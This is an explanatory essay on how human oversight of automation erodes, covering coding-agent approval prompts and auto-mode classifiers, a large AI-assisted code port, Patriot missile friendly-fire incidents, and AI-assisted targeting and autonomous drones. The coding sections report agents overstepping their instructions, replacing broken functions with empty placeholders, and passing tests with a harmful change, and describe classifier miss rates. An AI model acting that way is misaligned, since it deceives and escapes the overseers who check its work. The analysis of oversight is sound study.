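A *coding agent* is a language model with tools that let it act on a programmer's computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a login page. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gets stuck.

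An *approval prompt* appears when the agent is about to take an action its settings don't allow automatically. The user can refuse the action or allow it once. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can also allow that type of action for the rest of the session. To answer well, the user has to work out what the command would do, whether the task requires it, and whether it could be undone. Most commercial products give little help with this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt shows just the raw command on a single line.

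Approving actions is a different job from reviewing code, because an agent can delete data or expose a password while writing good code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

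### From every step to almost none

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before editing a file or running a command. In 2025, OpenAI offered three settings for Codex. Users could approve changes themselves, let the agent work freely inside the project folder but approve any action outside it, or give it full access.

Developers then found ways for agents to ask for approval less often. One was the *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can do little damage. Anthropic reported that automatic approval of sandboxed actions cut the number of prompts by 84%. Another was to have the agent write a plan, which the user approves as a whole.

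Users seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. A plan is easier to understand, and it is easy to change because the work hasn't started. Many of these rejections are probably requests for a better plan, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users object to a plan on principle.

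By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off approval prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

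| Arrangement | What the person approves | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| Step approval | Each edit or command | In the loop |
| Plan approval | The plan | In the loop for the plan, then on the loop if watching |
| Automatic approval | The finished work | On the loop if watching, otherwise out of the loop until the end |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a fast filter flags anything suspicious and a slower step reviews what was flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to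 step in.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

With auto-review, coding agents interrupt the user far less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI, where 720 of 10,000 actions would once have required a person's approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three.

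### What the users were catching

Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and 97% by August. These rates alone don't show how well users were checking.

Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

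The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few unusual requests might catch more, because they would be less tired of prompts.

The company was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. People with more at stake might pay closer attention, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect that. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none.

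Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

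People could instead write rules in advance, as in a living will. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and when the agent overreached, they usually approved it.

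### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Some users may be supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

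Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in instead of approving actions. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users seem to interrupt coding agents more to help them do the task correctly than to prevent harm. The most common reason in Anthropic's data was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption can prevent a harmful action only if the user notices in time. That is difficult when an agent works alone for long stretches, and the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between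 October 2025 and January 2026.

### Fatigue and commercial pressure

Users would tire of approval prompts even without competitive pressure. About a third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee called checking them "exhausting". Fatigue may also explain why Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, and automation bias could add to the decline.

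Commercial pressure discourages programmers from pausing to check each step. Another interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it worked. Trębacz and colleagues discuss fatigue as a security risk and separately mention the "large productivity costs" of waiting for approval. Writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) calls human approval a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though the more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. The company has also stopped charging most subscribers extra for the classifier used in automatic approval.

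The effect of rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to establish. They released automatic approval about a month apart, and Anthropic's August announcement includes a test in which its product resisted attacks better than OpenAI's. But neither company cites the other's product as a reason for the change.

The argument that competition will remove the human depends on the harm falling mostly on others. This is only partly true of coding agents, because the database an agent deletes often belongs to its own user. Users stopped approving each step anyway. If a person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and software catches 89%, even someone who bears all of the harm has little reason to keep approving commands by hand. A human safeguard can therefore disappear without competition if people are bad enough at the job.

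### Porting 535,000 lines in 11 days

Code review is also becoming impractical, because agents write code faster than people can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme example. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 agents at once to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising it. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released to the public.

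If a person reads 400 lines an hour, 535,000 lines take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. The change added 1,009,272 lines of new code, which would take 315 such days to read. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so a reader would need more than three hours for one minute's output. Someone who read day and night for all 11 days would have read about a tenth of the new code.

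Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a large set of them, written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. On one operating system, more than 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two AI reviewers also examined each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. They didn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

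Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun once every test passed, but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code began using it in June, and Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code. Other users could try a preview. By July, Sumner had fixed all 19 regressions he knew of, which were things that had worked before the port and then broke. The new version also fixed 128 older bugs.

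Sumner supervised the process more than the individual lines of code. Sumner decided to translate everything at once, tried the method on three files first, and changed the agents' instructions when the agents started replacing broken functions with empty placeholders. This was a substantial contribution, but a translation is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do, and most new software has no such reference.

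### Whether the software got worse

The evidence on quality is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers thought AI tools had made them faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools were from early 2025 and much weaker than today's agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted coding agents completed more pull requests, and the increase lasted. But more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

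Industry surveys in late 2026 were more negative. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey in which 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey, and these figures reflect respondents' impressions rather than records of incidents.

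Human review also has a poor record. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes major outages at seven organisations within five days in November 2026. Woodruff attributes all of them to systems that people had written, reviewed and tested in the old way. Microsoft, one of the seven, said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. One of its faulty updates had been in use for more than three months before it caused problems. Woodruff worries that companies are now weakening a process that already missed such faults.

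### What the programmer still decides

With automatic approval, the programmer still sets the goal and decides whether to accept the finished work and whether to release it. At the self-driving car company Nuro, for example, agents work overnight and engineers review the results in the morning.

A programmer who can refuse a release can veto faulty software. They have time to think, and nothing reaches customers until they agree. Sumner used this veto to hold back the new Bun after every test had passed. But refusing a release comes too late to stop an agent from deleting data or leaking a secret while it works. The programmer may not even find out, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

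The veto is also weaker when the programmer has no independent evidence. Bun's tests provided some, because they existed before the agents started work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from checking by a person to relying on evidence that the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. If the agents write the code, the tests and the review, approving the release can become a formality.

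Objections based on human values are the easiest to lose. Suppose the freight company asks an agent to make its bidding software win more loads. The agent changes one line so the software assumes drivers can work through the night. Every test passes and the company wins more business. A programmer who read that line might refuse it, but one who looked only at the test results would probably release it.

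## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: supervisors who did not overrule the machine

The crew of a Patriot battery, an American unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles, may have a minute or less to question its computer's output, whereas a programmer who doubts an agent's work can hold back the release for weeks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen, although people had the authority to prevent both shootdowns.

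A Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer estimates what the object is from its speed, course and other features. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). The operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's study of why its operators had failed.

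### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for that category were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land.

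The battery sent the jet an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The jet's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air traffic. The crew fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

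Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Accounts also differ on the battery's mode, and so on whether the crew approved the mistaken engagement or let it happen. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* puts the battery in automatic mode, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. The Ministry's description of a crew deciding whether to engage fits the second account better.

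Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence found that the aircraft was about to change course, and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also believed the Tornado was a missile aimed at them, so waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), and nobody was disciplined.

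### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until a person made a launcher ready, which in theory put a human back in the loop.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. The tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The director had unknowingly given the human approval that the new safeguard required, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Two missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

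The cause of the track on the computer is less clear. US Central Command concluded that the batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile, and Hawley reached the same conclusion in his 2007 report. In 2017, however, he attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. On this account, the interceptor flew to a position where there was nothing, and its own seeker then found White's jet, which happened to be nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

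The command centre may also have thought that two reports of the same missile confirmed each other. If the same interference caused both reports, the centre would have been counting one mistake twice, much as radiologists treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. White's father, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. If that is right, the director had very little time to recognise and correct the mistake. But Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for preparing the launchers, so the fault wasn't only in the design.

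Between the two shootdowns, a third Patriot crew took cover and left their battery running automatically. Its radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The F-16's pilot thought an enemy battery was targeting the plane and fired first, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

### A small error rate and a large share of the shots

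The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending during the 30-day campaign. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, probably with complete success. They also shot down two friendly jets, or about one for every 20,500 flights.

Despite that low error rate, two of the eleven engagements (the nine missiles and two jets), or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare misclassifications can account for a large share of the shots.

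The Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

### Hawley's explanation

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and letting it through could have killed millions. Patriots work lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first deployed them, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It reversed this policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the engagement.

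Hawley warned against this in 1992, in a paper on what was known about people supervising automated systems. The Army did the opposite of what he advised and reduced its crews' training and experience. In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley gave his paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A member of the investigating team told Hawley he had predicted everything that went wrong.

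In Hawley's analysis, automation had turned the operators into supervisors, but the Army kept training them as if it hadn't. They rehearsed routine drills and seldom practised deciding whether the computer was wrong. They had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whichever mode it is in.

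He places the Patriot in what human-factors researchers call the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. The machine isn't reliable enough to work without a person, but it does so much of the work that the person is out of practice and unaware of the situation when the machine fails. Manual control would avoid this but would be too slow against ballistic missiles.

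Better training might not be enough. The Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications and added a new command post to oversee firing decisions. But in 2006 tests of upgraded software, crews made mistakes like those of 2003. Hawley blames training that remained too short and too routine. His explanation is plausible but hard to check, because he admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job. He suspects that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a complex system reliably.

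Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reach a similar conclusion from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems. They argue that an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choices. The tactical director did not understand how the system chose targets, and the crew that fired on the Tornado did not know what was happening around their battery. Bode and Watts also worry that militaries have come to accept human control without these three conditions as normal.

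### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. Kahn and colleagues define an *omission* error as failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and a *commission* error as following its wrong directions.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, while others had only the gauges. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students weren't trained operators, but a similar bias affected experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

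Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and attributed the errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs attends less to the one that a machine seems to be handling. This is usually sensible, because the other jobs need doing and the machine is usually right. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught about a third of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

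High reliability also gives people little chance to learn from checking. If an operator investigates 50 tracks a day and the computer misclassifies one in 20,000, the operator will find a mistake about once every 400 days, and all the other checks will confirm that the computer was right. Anthropic's testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as a coding session went on, may have come to trust the machine in a similar way, but much faster.

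Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that working in a team doesn't remove it. An operator can intend to stay alert and still lose focus after hours in which nothing happens. Accountability may work better than instructions. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But a Patriot crew is also accountable for missing a real missile, which gives the crew a strong reason to fire.

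### The seconds available

Even an alert crew needs time to check. If a ballistic missile leaves the ground at 45 degrees, and air resistance and the curvature of the Earth are ignored, its flight time is

*t* = √(2*R*/*g*)

where *R* is its range and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A missile with a range of 150 km, the most that the United Nations allowed Iraq, takes about 175 seconds. Doubling the range to 300 km adds only 72 seconds.

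The crew gets only part of that time. In this example for the 150 km missile, every deduction is invented:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's total flight | 175 |
| Before the radar has detected and classified it | −60 |
| Interceptor's flight | −30 |
| Margin for hitting it high above the ground | −25 |
| Left for the crew | 60 |

Suppose the crew takes 15 seconds to notice the alarm and read the track, and five more to send a friend-or-foe query. They then ask headquarters through a neighbouring battery, as the crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to do. The question and the answer each pass through two radio links, which takes another 40 seconds at ten seconds a link. That uses up the minute and leaves no time to consider the answer. A direct data link that already showed friendly aircraft would save most of that time, so better equipment could make the veto more useful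 even if the crew worked no faster.

Operators of C-RAM, the gun system that Scharre describes, have even less time. By the same formula, a mortar round fired from four kilometres away lands in about 29 seconds. But they have a much narrower question to answer, and the answer should usually be clear because aircraft don't normally fly like falling mortar rounds. This is a good reason to expect the human check to work better than it did with the Patriot, though it doesn't show how many mistakes C-RAM operators catch.

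### The Navy's version

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as the Patriot defends ground forces, and it can also fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how much depends on the organisation using them. In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, whereas the Navy prefers people to decide. Several qualified sailors help to identify each track, even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

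These habits address several of the failures of 2003, but they don't stop a crew from misreading a working machine. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before. A safeguard that relies on human judgment can fail because operators trust a machine that is wrong, as the Patriot crews did, or overlook one that is right, as the *Vincennes* crew did. Making operators more sceptical of the machine could make the second kind of failure more likely.

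A case similar to the Patriot shootdowns occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, also an Aegis ship, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which describes the Navy's investigation, the ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The jet's crew ejected before the ship's missile hit. A second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of the other jet.

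The sailors on watch didn't know that their friend-or-foe system wasn't working, and they ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of its group. Investigators blamed weak training and faulty equipment, but they also found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information available.

The comparison between the services therefore suggests that training and doctrine change what operators pay attention to, and probably which mistakes they make. Three well-known disasters can't show which service makes fewer mistakes, because we would also need to know how many times each service correctly held its fire.

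### A veto that took the Patriot out of the fight

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was a far stronger veto than the standby order, because a crew could no longer fire by misunderstanding its own system. Hawley thinks the rule took the Patriot "out of the fight", since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for approval.

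The Patriots didn't fire again in that campaign, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The Americans bore much of the harm from these mistakes themselves, which gave them a reason to accept a slow human check that a freight company would lack. But the check also carried little risk, because Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles. In a large missile attack it could lead to many deaths, and Hawley himself thinks that people who had to approve each shot could then be overwhelmed and that the machine should do most of the work.

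## Target selection in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

A Patriot crew has little time because a missile may already be on its way, but an officer who approves an air strike on a building usually has no such deadline. In Gaza and Iran, the time for each decision depended mainly on how many targets the military wanted to strike and how many people it assigned to check them. An officer with too many targets to check can remain in the loop but have only a nominal veto. In Ukraine, the enemy can cut off a drone's pilot completely by jamming the radio link.

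### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described an AI system called Lavender that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

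The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said the army had checked a sample and knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Confirming the target's sex would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone.

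The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers, and the two sides contradict each other about what Lavender did. But both accounts of the review could be true, because an army can require an independent examination and still leave its analysts no time to do one.

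### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). They chose and planned strikes using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications in one display. Maven also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon, and an officer can find a target and order the strike on the same screen.

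Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude, which could help list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the combined system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, says that American forces carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target or only that it helped plan the attack, so the figure doesn't show how often AI chose what to bomb. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that a Pentagon official said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users.

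Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. The White House figure works out at about 342 targets a day. Suppose that each target needs one reviewer and that a reviewer can spend ten hours a day on the work:

| Reviewers | Targets per reviewer each day | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 34 | 17 minutes 30 seconds |
| 1 | 342 | 1 minute 45 seconds |

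At Lavender's reported 20 seconds per target, one person could get through the whole day's list in under two hours.

The last two rows use the size of a real team. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs the war, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The table shows how much a staffing decision can weaken a veto without changing any rule about who must approve a strike. It doesn't show how long anyone really had, because lawyers and intelligence analysts also review targets.

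Competition doesn't fully explain those cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's wider civilian-protection programme in 2025, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority. The programme called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

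Reviewers could also spend more time on some targets than on others. If software flagged the tenth of targets most likely to have civilians nearby, ten reviewers would have almost three hours for each of those. But the software can't flag a school that isn't in its data.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 dead, most of them children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. The school, which had its own website by 2026, was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

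The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. In CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment pointed to the United States within a week. In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the report. At that point, the administration had not directly accepted responsibility or released the Pentagon's findings.

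Nobody has established whether AI helped to select the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that American investigators had considered the possibility, but officials told the newspaper that human error was more likely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites interviews with former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who thought that the base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the new wall and the school's separate entrance.

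Klare, by contrast, writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. A third stage of the damage assessment, a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, might resolve the contradiction. Cohen's sources said that military leaders had delayed ordering it for months.

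If Albergotti's sources are right, haste was not the main problem. Analysts had years to notice the school, and reviewers normally recheck a target in the last day or two before a strike. Given another hour with the same outdated map, an officer would probably have approved the target again unless they used the time to look for new evidence. An AI could do some of that searching, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

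On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She told the commission that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Her testimony concerned a general danger and didn't establish what happened in Minab.

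In both Gaza and Iran, the militaries selecting targets say that people still approve them, so neither case exactly fits the argument that competition pushes humans out of the decision. But an army that can find targets faster also has a reason to approve them faster, because time spent checking reduces its advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

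### How jamming cuts off the pilot

Many small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video and steers by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The jammer has an advantage because it is usually near the target, so the drone flies towards it and away from the pilot.

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. The jammer's signal at the drone is therefore stronger than the pilot's by a factor of

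(*P*<sub>j</sub>/*P*<sub>p</sub>) × (*d*<sub>p</sub>/*d*<sub>j</sub>)²

where *P*<sub>j</sub> and *P*<sub>p</sub> are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and *d*<sub>j</sub> and *d*<sub>p</sub> are their distances from the drone. Suppose the pilot transmits at 1 watt from 10 km away, and a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from the drone. The jammer's signal is then 4,000 times stronger, and at 100 metres it is about 100,000 times stronger. Pilots can improve their chances with directional antennas or by switching frequencies rapidly, but the link is still most likely to fail in the last seconds of the attack. Hills and trees can also block the signal as the drone descends.

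A piloted drone that loses its link to the pilot will probably miss, but one with a small onboard computer can keep following the image of the target and finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, an army needs an average of about 6.7 piloted drones per hit, but only about 1.3 with autonomous navigation. Even if the computer doubled the price of a drone, each hit would cost less than half as much.

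This is very strong pressure to remove the human, and it doesn't depend on the enemy having autonomous drones. As long as the enemy has jammers, an army gains by relying less on the pilot. In that respect, the contest resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than the stag hunt.

Both armies also fly drones that jamming can't cut off from their pilots, because the video and commands travel through a thin optical fibre that the drone trails behind it. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a person in control until impact. An army that wanted to keep its pilots could use more of these drones if it accepted the shorter range.

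The simplest autonomous drones leave an important decision to a person. The pilot chooses a particular vehicle, for example, and the drone takes over for the final approach. What the pilot loses is the chance to change course at the last moment, as the American officer over Serbia did on seeing a church steeple. More advanced drones choose the target themselves:

| Type of drone | What a person chooses | What happens if the radio link fails |
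|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | The target and the final course | The attack usually fails |
| Automatic final approach | The target | The attack continues, and nobody can call it off |
| Automatic target selection | An area or a type of target | The drone can still find and attack something |

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

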